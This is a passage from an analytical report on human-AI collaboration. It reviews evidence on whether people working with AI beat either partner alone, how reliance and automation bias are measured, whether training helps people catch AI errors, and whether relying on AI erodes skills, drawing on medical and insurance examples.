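Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well an AI system did alone, and how well the two did together. The researchers expressed the resulting 370 comparisons as Hedges' g, which is the gap between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

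On average, the pair did worse than the better partner alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), but better than people alone by 0.64. So AI usually helped the person, but an employer who cared only about the measured result would on average have done better to let the stronger partner work alone.

The pair scored 0.27 below the better partner alone when people chose between fixed options, as in diagnosis or spotting fakes, and 0.19 above when they created something, such as a text or an image. The gain is based on only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task probably isn't. One suggested explanation is that creative work mixes parts that need human insight with routine parts that AI does well.

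The other big influence was who was stronger alone. Pairs gained 0.46 when the person was stronger and lost 0.54 when the AI was. One team had run the same experiment on different tasks, with AI that was right 73% of the time in both of these:

- People alone spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time, and with the AI they reached 69%, which is worse than the AI.
- People alone identified birds 81% of the time, and with the AI they reached 90%, which is better than either.

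Vaccaro and colleagues think people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the software. This fits the formula, because someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one is unlikely to catch many of the AI's errors without also overruling its correct answers.

These results are now dated. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that most of the experiments tested older kinds of software, and that the researchers found no overall effect in either direction when they looked at 2022 and 2023 alone. It was reasonable to hope that the loss was already disappearing.

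The experiments also tested few ways for people and AI to work together. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice, and only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task. Few experiments told people the correct answers afterwards. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) found tentative signs that those few had better results.

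Luck would also tend to produce a small loss, because the "better partner" is whichever scored higher in that experiment, and on a short test some of its lead is luck. I doubt that luck explains a gap of 0.54, but it may explain part of the average loss.

### What newer studies find

The loss persists with generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for these systems, this time using AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the data. The agents add new papers as they appear, and by late October 2026 the analysis covered 420. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53, much as before, but they did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 without the most unusual experiments.

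Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons contribute to that second result, because the other experiments never measured the AI alone and so can't show whether the person added anything to it. The researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage, though an AI model from a different company re-examined another 30 and found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so most of the AI models in it are probably well behind today's. Where the AI already outperforms the person, newer models should widen the gap unless people get better at judging them.

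In three medical trials, doctors working with AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone. In a trial of 50 physicians published in 2024, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the model alone scored 16 points more than the physicians who didn't have it. A later trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, tried two ways of fitting AI into the work of 70 clinicians. They averaged 85% and 82%, against 75% without AI. This suggests that better design may help doctors benefit from AI, but the AI alone scored 90%. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a third trial, on how to treat patients, in which physicians with GPT-4 did better than those without it but took longer, and did not clearly beat the model alone.

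Older image-reading software shows the same pattern. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, reanalysed 8,723 readings of chest X-rays and possible melanomas in six settings. In all six, clinicians with AI did better than clinicians alone but worse than the AI alone.

The medical evidence is still thin, however. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten eligible studies by mid-2025. Its estimate of the effect on diagnostic accuracy rests on two of them and is too imprecise to be useful.

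Some recent studies do find synergy. *CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 experienced developers and five AI models on programming problems. The models alone solved 0.67% of them, the developers alone 18.89%, and developers with AI 31.11%. But the researchers had kept only problems that leading models nearly always failed, and had added enough tedious work to make solving them by hand inefficient. The study shows that synergy is possible on problems selected to need both partners, but not how common such problems are at work. Today's models can probably solve some of these problems alone.

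Trivia is a similar case. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI agents in a tournament with questions written to exploit the weaknesses of both. Together they did better than either alone. The players generally handled advice well, missing a correct suggestion in 3.9% of cases and following a wrong one in 1.7%. But when one of their two AI teammates agreed with their own wrong answer, they failed to take up the correct answer from the other 64.5% of the time.

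### When two can beat one

A claims handler and the software can do better together than either alone only if they sometimes make different mistakes. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, give two reasons why their mistakes may differ. One partner may have information that the other lacks, or they may be good at different things. In one of their experiments, an AI estimated house prices from a table of data, and people saw its estimate together with a photograph of the house. The photograph gave people information the AI lacked, and the pair did better than either partner alone. A phone call with the policyholder can also give a handler information the software lacks. If the insurer gives the software everything she knows, including a transcript of the call, it may make the software more accurate but leave her with less to contribute.

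If people and AI make different mistakes, they could do better together than either would alone, but only if somebody works out whose answer to use. People can find this hard, partly because they misjudge their own ability relative to the AI's.

People and AI can also answer separately and have a formula combine their answers, so that nobody has to decide whom to trust. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* reports that combined diagnoses from physicians and language models were more accurate than those of either group alone. But in a tournament to forecast the success of new ventures, described in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), adding the best human expert's forecasts to the best model's brought no improvement, and adding weak forecasters to strong ones generally made the combined forecasts worse.

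Another way is to divide the work. Suppose that, of every 1,000 claims, the software gets 95% of the 900 ordinary ones right but only 45% of the 100 odd ones, which makes 90% overall. If the handler values the odd ones herself and gets 70 right, and the software decides the rest, the total is 925 correct payouts. This is slightly more than the 922 she achieved by checking everything, and she looks at only a tenth as many claims.

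The evidence for dividing the work is encouraging but weak. In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found more synergy where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but those experiments may have differed in other ways. In practice, it is hard to know which claims are odd. The software's confidence may not help much, since in the trivia tournament it was little better than chance at showing who was right when people and AI disagreed. An insurer could use cruder signs, such as a missing invoice, a very short description or a type of damage that rarely appears in the old claims.

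### Measuring appropriate reliance

A human-AI pair's total score doesn't show why the pair falls short. To find out, researchers have to look at individual decisions, and they don't agree on how. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 such studies. Ten of them counted how often people accepted wrong advice (over-reliance) and rejected correct advice (under-reliance). But this method also counts people as over-reliant when they had already reached the same wrong answer without the software.

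Another ten studies recorded the person's own answer first and then looked only at cases where she and the AI disagreed and one of them was right. This gives two measures. Relative AI reliance is how often she switches to the AI's answer when she was wrong and it was right. Relative self-reliance is how often she keeps her own answer when she was right and the AI was wrong. Ideally, both would be 100%. The remaining two studies assessed whether the AI's influence made the final decision better or worse.

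Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, applied the two measures to 46 physicians, who made 736 decisions on dermatology questions. Each physician first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer with the sources it cited, and could change their own answer. The results below are calculated from the counts in the paper.

| Physician's first answer | AI's answer | Decisions | Right in the end |
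|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

Relative AI reliance was 64.3% (110 of 171) and relative self-reliance was 64.6% (31 of 48). The researchers place this in the "appropriate reliance" range, since the physicians were clearly not just deferring to the AI. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

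But the AI was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The physicians ended up with the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where it was wrong, and with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 where it was right. They would have scored higher by copying the AI every time. Always siding with whoever was right would have brought them to 94%, so the pair could have beaten the AI alone. A pair can therefore score respectably on both measures and still do worse than its AI, because the measures leave out how often each kind of disagreement arises. In those disagreements, the physician was the one in the wrong more than three times as often as the AI.

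Physicians were more likely to follow the AI's advice, right or wrong, when they thought a cited source supported it. They adopted correct advice 76.9% of the time when they saw support, compared with 34% when they saw none. But when the advice was wrong and their own answer was correct, they kept their answer only 34.8% of the time when they saw support, compared with 92% when they saw none. The last two figures rest on 48 decisions, and the sources were not assigned at random, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, insurers who want handlers to check AI output will be tempted to add citations to it, and a citation that looks relevant may instead persuade handlers to stop checking.

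These measures also require people to answer before they see the AI's answer, which most workplaces don't ask them to do. Answering first may change the result. An analysis of 52 clinical studies, whose abstract appears in HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, found larger benefits when clinicians saw the case and the AI's output together than when they judged the case first. This conflicts with the evidence Green cites for having people write down a preliminary decision, so an insurer would have to try both approaches.

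### From crowd workers to professionals

Most evidence on appropriate reliance comes from people who don't do the job in question. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, and seven used simulated AI. A crowd worker judging an insurance claim would have little to lose from a bad guess and no experience with claims. One would expect professionals to do better, and in the 2026 meta-analysis crowd workers did gain less from AI than other participants.

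However, professionals' larger gains over working alone don't mean that they beat the AI. The physicians in the trials above did no better with AI than the AI did alone. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant difference in synergy between types of participant. So the use of non-professional participants doesn't fully explain why pairs fall short, although how far they fall short in any particular job is unknown.

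Trials with professionals are also biased, perhaps in the opposite direction. They mostly use written cases, which the AI can read as well as the doctor can. A doctor in a consulting room also sees how the patient walks in and can ask another question, so the trials may understate what professionals add. In the X-ray data, the shortfall against the AI was smaller for radiologists who also had the patient's history, which fits this explanation, though the difference could be chance. In the 52 clinical studies, junior clinicians gained more from AI than senior ones, so a result from trainees may be a poor guide to a handler with twenty years' experience.

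### What joint accuracy leaves out

Employers may have good reasons, such as responsibility, to keep a person involved even where that lowers the score. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* lists among AI's weaknesses that it "cannot bear responsibility". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a condition called tracing, which requires that the system's behaviour can be traced to a person who understood it and could influence it. A handler who approves every payout doesn't automatically meet that condition, but a manager who chose the software, tests it monthly and can switch it off might. In the third row of the first table, the handler's checking leads to 16 extra wrong payouts per 1,000. For burst pipes, making the manager answerable seems a much better way to secure responsibility, because it avoids those errors, but for prison sentences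 most people would want somebody to answer for each decision.

Average accuracy can also hide unfairness. Suppose 900 of 1,000 policyholders write fluent English and 100 don't. One arrangement gets 60 claims wrong in the first group and 10 in the second. Another gets 30 and 40 wrong. Both are 93% accurate, but the second gets four in ten claims wrong for people who don't write fluent English. Adding a person doesn't reliably help. In a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes, participants judged defendants before trial with or without a risk score. The score didn't make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them.

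Experiments usually score only the first decision, so they miss errors that are corrected when people use their right to object. If the software alone values 90 claims in 100 correctly, and five of the ten wrong figures are too low, those five policyholders have a reason to complain. A handler with time to listen might fix four of them, bringing the total to 94. That is more than she achieved by checking every claim, because the policyholders have told her where to look. Some people with correct valuations will complain too, and she will wrongly raise a few of those. The policyholder who described a ruined kitchen in three lines of poor English is probably the least likely to complain.

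## Does training make people better at working with AI and catching its errors?

Many underpaid policyholders will never complain, so the handler has to catch most of the software's errors herself. Nearly everyone in this debate, from EU lawmakers to British ministers, wants to train her to do this. It is hard to say whether such training works, because few researchers have compared trained people with untrained ones.

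### Trained doctors and planted errors

The most worrying result comes from a study in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, for which a team led from Lahore University of Management Sciences recruited 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. That is far more training than Britain's 20-minute foundation courses offer, and an employer could probably satisfy Article 4 of the AI Act with much less.

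Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use their normal reference sources and, if they wanted, read a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o. A randomly chosen half got the model's recommendations unchanged. The other half got the same cases, but the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors.

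In *Trust or Verify* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), physicians were scored under a plan registered before the trial. They earned points for plausible diagnoses, for the findings that supported or counted against each one, for their top choice and for sensible next steps. Three doctors did the scoring without knowing which group each answer came from.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9%, and those given recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the loss was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). On the top diagnosis alone, it was 18.3 points. These figures average all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the errors lowered scores only in those three cases, the loss there was about 28 points.

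Every physician in the trial had taken the course, so we can conclude that 20 hours of training didn't remove automation bias, but not that it had no effect. If untrained physicians would have lost 25 points, the course prevented nearly half the loss. If they would have lost 14, as the trained physicians did, it gave no protection, and if they would have lost only 8, it made physicians more prone to the bias. To find out, researchers would need four groups: trained and untrained physicians, each with and without planted errors.

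The 14-point difference may also overstate automation bias, because the comparison group had correct recommendations. A physician who spotted a planted error, ignored the recommendation and worked out the case unaided would probably still score lower than a colleague who received correct advice.

An earlier trial by the same team gives some idea of how much of the loss came from bad advice. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians completed the trial, again all trained. Those who could consult a language model scored 71.4%, and those who couldn't scored 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. This is almost exactly the estimated loss on the spoiled cases. The match may be a coincidence, because the two trials tested different groups of physicians. But much of the loss could have come from physicians not getting useful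 help, and less of it from their accepting bad advice. A group without any AI in the later trial would have helped to separate the two.

The trial may understate the problem in another respect. Half the recommendations in the second group were wrong, which should make an alert reader suspicious by the third or fourth case. A claims handler whose software is wrong one time in ten has much less reason to become suspicious.

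The researchers drew a more hopeful lesson from their earlier trial, that physicians need AI education to work well with these systems. Using a language model raised scores by 27.5 points among the trained Pakistani physicians, but GPT-4 added only 2 points in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), where physicians had no such course. This comparison may overstate the effect of training, because the Pakistani physicians scored 42.6% without AI, compared with 74% for Goh's, and so had far more to gain from any help. Even with training and the language model, they scored 11.5 points less than the model did alone, and they were no faster than colleagues who used only conventional resources.

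### A warning light beside each answer

In 2026 the Lahore team tested a cue for how far to trust each particular answer, which a course can't provide. The trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, had 72 physicians, all with AI training (at least 10 hours, according to the registry entry by Lahore University of Management Sciences). Each evaluated six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and this time everyone got three with planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the cue, which had two parts.

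The first part was a reminder at the top of the panel of how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical tests. The second was a rating of the recommendation below it, with a coloured signal. The rating was the average of confidence scores from three models made by different companies. The signal was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. So if ChatGPT normally got 80% of cases right, and the three models gave 90%, 60% and 75%, the average of 75% would turn the signal red.

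Among the trained physicians, those with the cue scored 7.6 points more than those without it (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true gain from the cue could be small or large. A plausible explanation is that the physicians already knew from their course that ChatGPT makes mistakes, but did not know which answers to doubt.

A similar light could help the claims handler a good deal. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 claims contain a wrong figure, and the light turns red for 80 of those and for 180 of the 900 correct ones. She would then have 260 claims to examine, and about three in ten would be wrong, compared with one in ten of all claims. The other 740 would contain only 20 errors. In the same working day, she could spend nearly four times as long on each flagged claim.

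The light would probably perform worse at work than in the trial, though. The researchers planted the trial's errors, and a model may easily notice an error it would never have made itself. At work, the errors that matter are those the software makes unprompted. One of the three judging models was GPT-5.1, which also generated the recommendations and may well be confident in its own mistakes. Models from other companies were trained on much of the same text and may make some of the same mistakes.

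There is also a risk that people move their trust from the software to the light. If the handler stops looking at green claims, the insurer has added a second automatic system and has no more oversight than before. That could still be worthwhile, but the insurer should then judge the light by how many errors it misses, and shouldn't count the handler as a check on it. The researchers tested both parts of the cue together in a single session, so they can't tell which part helped, or whether people would still notice a red light after six months.

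### Lessons in prompting

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, reports the closest thing to a direct test of training against AI errors, in a study of Boston Consulting Group consultants who used GPT-4. Weaker consultants gained more than stronger ones on tasks that the model could do well. The researchers also chose a task that it was likely to get wrong, in which consultants used interview comments and financial data to make a business recommendation and justify it in a memo. Human graders judged whether the recommendation was correct.

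One group worked without AI, another had GPT-4, and a third had GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it. According to MIT Sloan, the group with GPT-4 alone did 13 percentage points worse than the group without AI, and the group that also got the overview did 24 points worse than the group without AI.

The people who had learned to prompt did worst when the AI was wrong. Dell'Acqua explains the losses by saying that people would "kind of switch off their brains and follow what AI recommends". That could explain why both groups using AI did worse, but not why the trained group did 11 points worse than the untrained one. Perhaps better prompts produced wrong answers that were more detailed and therefore more convincing. Or lessons in using a tool may encourage people to use it even where they shouldn't. The researchers tested neither idea. Because the 11-point difference comes from a single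 task, it is weak evidence that prompting lessons do harm, but better evidence that they don't protect people from the AI's errors. This matters because the British government's benchmark includes writing prompts but doesn't list spotting wrong answers as a separate skill.

### A training day at Gap Inc.

Companies also teach ways of working with AI beyond prompts. Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, tried two at a training day for Gap Inc., the American clothes retailer. They divided 388 employees into 194 pairs, all with access to Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

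Each pair first had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for adopting AI in their part of the business. Half the pairs worked however they liked. The other half had to meet on a video call, talk the plan through, and ask Copilot to write a first draft from the transcript.

The people who had worked freely then got ordinary lessons on Copilot's features and on prompts. The others learned to treat AI as a "thought partner", like a smart intern who needs background information and several rounds of comments, and practised working with it that way. Everyone then worked alone on a reply to three worries about AI: privacy, job losses and energy use. An AI model graded everything.

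| | Free method, then ordinary lessons | Prescribed method, then "thought partner" lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that handed in a plan | 93 of 97 | 71 of 97 |
| Average score for the plan, out of 22 | 15.6 | 10.7 |
| People who handed in a reply | 123 of 194 | 87 of 194 |
| Average score for the reply, out of 20 | 17.3 | 18.1 |
| Replies with a perfect score | 76 | 67 |

The prescribed method clearly did badly, partly because technical trouble kept some pairs from meeting on a call. But the 22 pairs known to have followed the method properly scored 12.5, hardly better than the 12.3 of the 23 pairs that couldn't meet, and both groups scored far lower than the pairs that worked freely. The researchers suggest that talking, meeting and prompting in a fixed order took up effort that the other pairs could put into the plan, and that Copilot, drafting from a transcript, had too little information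 about the company.

The evidence for the "thought partner" lessons is much weaker than the perfect scores suggest. The researchers had planned to compare average scores, and the difference they found could easily be chance. Two thirds of all replies had full marks, which left little room for anyone to do better. After seeing this, the researchers compared the share of perfect replies instead, and found 77% among people with the new lessons against 62% among the others. But these figures leave out people who didn't hand in a reply, including more than half of the group with the new lessons. Of everyone assigned to each group, 35% of those with the new lessons wrote a perfect reply, compared with 39% of those with ordinary ones. The lessons may have helped the people who finished, or weaker writers may have been less likely to hand in a reply.

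Other flaws affect both results:

- The group with free methods and ordinary lessons worked in the morning and the other group in the afternoon. The gap in the first task is about three times the largest effect of time of day that the researchers found in the literature, so tiredness is unlikely to explain it all. A slow network that afternoon might explain more.
- The AI grader favoured long documents, and the pairs that worked freely wrote 740 words on average against 454. Allowing for length reduces the gap from 5.0 points to 3.3. The grader was also more generous than human graders, who often disagreed with each other.
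- The group that got the "thought partner" lessons had just struggled with the prescribed method and came to the second task with a lower opinion of AI.
- All five researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot. They did publish most of these flaws themselves.

The experiment's two tasks involved producing documents, not catching an AI's errors. Its results are most useful to employers who want to prescribe how people use AI. For example, an insurer that plans to have every claims handler follow a six-step script with the software should first try the script on two teams, counting the unfinished claims and checking the quality of the finished ones.

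### Finding out who was right

Most research on people and AI gives participants little chance to learn. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. In the typical study, people attended a single session, had no practice, and judged about 30 cases without learning which answers were correct. Only 10 of the studies included any outcome feedback. In the May 2026 version of their analysis, Berger and colleagues compared the results of studies with and without this feedback.

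Synergy was slightly positive where people got feedback (g = 0.12) and slightly negative where they didn't (g = −0.17), though both estimates are compatible with zero. The interesting difference appeared when the AI also explained its answers:

| AI explained its answers | Comparisons | Synergy (g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| With feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

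A credible interval is the range that has a 95% probability of containing the true value, given the researchers' assumptions. People who saw explanations but never learned the correct answers clearly did worse than the better partner alone. People who got both explanations and correct answers seem to have done better than the better partner alone, but the interval includes zero. When the AI gave no explanations, learning the correct answers made no noticeable difference.

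This pattern makes sense on the claims desk. Suppose the software undervalues a kitchen by £600 and lists its reasons, including the policyholder's short description. That reason looks sensible, and without feedback the handler has no cause to question it. After she has compared twenty such claims with a surveyor's valuations, the explanation becomes useful to her because she knows that a short description means the figure may be too low.

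But Berger and colleagues can't establish that feedback caused the better results, because none of the 74 studies randomly assigned who received it. The studies with feedback also used different tasks, AI systems and participants from those without. Pairs tend to gain when the person is the stronger partner, so if researchers who gave feedback also chose tasks that people are good at, feedback would look helpful even if it did nothing. The pattern survived when the team accounted for each characteristic that Vaccaro's team had recorded, but unrecorded differences could still explain it. For example, researchers who give feedback may also write clearer instructions.

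The 24 comparisons are also weaker evidence than 24 independent ones would be, because they come from at most ten studies, and comparisons within one study often share the same task and AI.

Some evidence suggests that the true benefit could be larger. Most studies report one average for the whole session, which mixes early cases, before people could have learned anything, with later ones. In three studies with case-by-case results, Berger's team found that people came to rely more on the AI when it outperformed them, but only when they had informative signals to learn from.

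People learn most when feedback is accurate and prompt and the case contains visible clues to the right answer. A claims handler would learn more from a surveyor's valuation that arrives the next day, with photographs attached, than from a complaint four months later about a claim she can't remember.

### Skill in questioning the machine

If feedback helps, it is presumably by making people better at judging AI, and there is some evidence that this skill determines who benefits. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) had 179 students, most of them engineering undergraduates at Texas A&M University, teach themselves how language models work. The students were to study at least three hours a day for three days. One group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the other could use anything except language models.

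The ChatGPT group scored 56% on the final exam and the other group 48%. A skill that Anand and Idan call AI interaction competence predicted which students gained most from ChatGPT. It is the ability to ask precise questions, check the answers and refine them over several rounds. Beginners who had this skill gained a lot, much more than beginners without it. Good grades and prior knowledge of the subject did not predict who gained most.

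The experiment doesn't show that employers should teach this skill, because students who were already good at questioning an AI may have been more careful people. The paper is also inconsistent about how the researchers measured the skill. The list of survey questions includes students' own assessment of it, while the results section describes it as inferred from behaviour, so an insurer that wanted to test its handlers for the skill wouldn't know which measure to copy. Since the students were using language models to study language models, skill with the tool and knowledge of the subject are hard to separate. More students also dropped out of the group without ChatGPT (20, against 9), which makes the exam scores harder to compare.

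The researchers did randomly assign some help to beginners in the ChatGPT group. Those who got a map of the essential topics, in a recommended order, scored 45%, compared with 38% for beginners who got no help. The difference could be due to chance, but scores in the map group were also less spread out, and the map seemed to help most where AI skills were weakest. Beginners who had to study for an extra hour each day scored 37%, so more time with the AI didn't help. The paper recommends that employers offer courses of 60 to 90 minutes on prompting and verification, but the researchers didn't test such courses.

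A different approach is to let trainees do more of the work. Passalacqua, Pellerin and colleagues (2024), in *Practice With Less AI Makes Perfect*, trained 102 participants on a factory-style quality-control task. The AI made the decisions for some trainees and only helped others make them. Those who made the decisions themselves were more motivated and engaged, learned more, and coped better when the AI failed.

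This fits Bainbridge's account of control rooms. The call-centre study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues seems to point the other way, because the agents who followed the assistant most closely improved most during outages, but those agents were also deciding for themselves which suggestions to use, and the outages were used to measure only their speed. Passalacqua and colleagues created an AI failure and examined how people handled it, which is much closer to an overseer's job. Their study was an experiment on one task, so it offers little guidance on how long the advantage lasts, or on a job like the claims desk, where a wrong figure is much harder to see than a scratched component.

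### A course for the claims desk

An insurer that had to choose now should spend most of its training budget on practice with real claims whose value is already known. The handler would value each claim, see the software's figure and its reasons, decide which figure to use, and immediately learn what the surveyor found. This combines feedback, explanations and practice in deciding, the features with the best evidence, although the evidence for feedback comes only from comparing different studies. Medical schools have begun to try something similar. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then did an exercise with a chatbot in a purpose-built web application.

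The choice of practice claims matters as much as the number. Suppose again that the software gets 95% of ordinary claims right but only 45% of odd ones, and that one claim in ten is odd. If the trainer picks 50 claims at random, about five will be odd, and the software will have got perhaps three of those wrong, which is too few to reveal a pattern. If the trainer picks 25 ordinary claims and 25 odd ones, the handler will see about 14 errors among the odd claims and one among the ordinary ones, making the difference easy to see. The trainer then has to tell her that odd claims are rare in practice, or she will distrust the software on ordinary claims too.

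Lessons in prompting deserve a smaller share of training, as a way to get more out of a chatbot rather than a safeguard against its errors. General warnings that AI makes mistakes are worth an hour, but the Pakistani physicians had 20 hours of training that included critical evaluation, and planted errors still hurt their performance badly. An on-screen cue may do more for the same money, if someone checks that it works on the software's real errors.

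Some of this training will also go out of date when the provider issues a new version. A fresh set of 50 claims after each major update would show her what had changed and let the insurer test the update before using it to value thousands of kitchens.

The insurer should also test the course, by assigning handlers at random to be trained or not and planting a few wrong figures among both groups' claims. It has to count the good figures they overrule as well as the errors they catch, because a course that helps them catch more errors can still lower accuracy if they also overrule more good figures. The handler who raised accuracy from 90% to 92.2% did so by catching half of the software's errors and overruling 2% of its good figures. After the course, she might catch 70% of the errors but overrule 6% of the good figures. If she still corrects four in five of the errors she catches, she now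 fixes 56 claims in every 1,000 and spoils 54, and accuracy falls to 90.2%.

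## Does relying on AI wear away the skills that checking it requires?

Suppose the handler finishes her course and her checking raises accuracy from 90% to 92.2%. She then spends two years mostly approving figures. If lack of practice cuts the share of errors she catches from 50% to 30%, and the share of caught errors she corrects from 80% to 60%, she fixes 18 claims in every 1,000 while still making 18 correct ones wrong. Her checking would no longer improve accuracy, but her approval record would look much the same as before.

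Human-centred AI requires people both to work with AI and to oversee it. If working with AI wears away the skills needed to oversee it, the principle undermines itself. Bainbridge predicted this loss of skill in control rooms, and many workers now fear it. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey of American health workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI.

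Three different things could happen to the handler:

- She could once value a flooded kitchen unaided and no longer can. This is deskilling, and she would need practice to recover.
- She joined after the software arrived and never learned to value one. Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026), in *When AI performs, what remains?*, use the term never-skilling for this, from a paper on medical education. She would need to be taught from scratch.
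- She can still do it, but looks less carefully while the software is around. If the insurer switched it off for good, she might be back to normal within days.

The last of these may matter most for oversight, though it sounds the mildest, because the software is normally on when she is supposed to be checking it. The three are hard to tell apart in most studies.

### Fewer adenomas in Poland

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Doctors are usually assessed by the share of examinations in which they find at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 doctors at four Polish centres, with 28 years' experience on average. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks suspicious growths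 on the screen. As part of a trial, the software was on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

| Examinations | Number | Share with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

The main comparison covers the 1,443 examinations done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The doctors' detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

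A before-and-after comparison can mislead, and this one had several ways to do so:

- Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations went from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been more hurried, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, and the fall remained, but they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come in.
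- Part of any high score is luck, which tends not to last. The centres that started with the highest rates fell furthest. The five women among the doctors went from 37.5% to 22.4%, and the 14 men, who had started at 25.2%, also ended at 22.4%.
- New technology often brings other changes to how a clinic works, as Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). Osmani also doubted that doctors with so much experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might only have changed their habits.

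The bottom row of the table shows that, with the software on, the doctors still found adenomas in fewer patients than before they had it, though that difference could be chance. Perhaps their skills had declined by more than the software helped. Or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors less time. Either would lower both of the later rates, and the 3-point gap between them would be the software's ordinary benefit. The study doesn't show which explanation is right.

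The doctors also found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so there is no sign that they missed more of the most dangerous growths, although these are rare enough that a small change could go unnoticed. In a published reply to a letter from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), the Polish team described the study as hypothesis-generating. That seems right, and Sánchez (2026) treats the finding in much the same way in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis.

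### Norway and Japan

Two other studies found no loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had detection software, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they had the software, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it was removed. The rate for the seven inexperienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for the kinds of patients they saw, that final rate was no better than their starting rate.

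The Norwegian researchers suggest a way to reconcile this with the Polish result. The Polish doctors used AI on some days and not others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. The decline in Poland may therefore have been a lapse in attention that ends when doctors stop using the software.

That is plausible, but the Norwegian study is less reassuring than it looks. Its estimate for the experienced doctors is imprecise enough to allow for a fall to about 23%, nearly as bad as in Poland. The software never helped those doctors, and they may have largely ignored it and so never come to depend on it. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase, and two years of ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill in that group.

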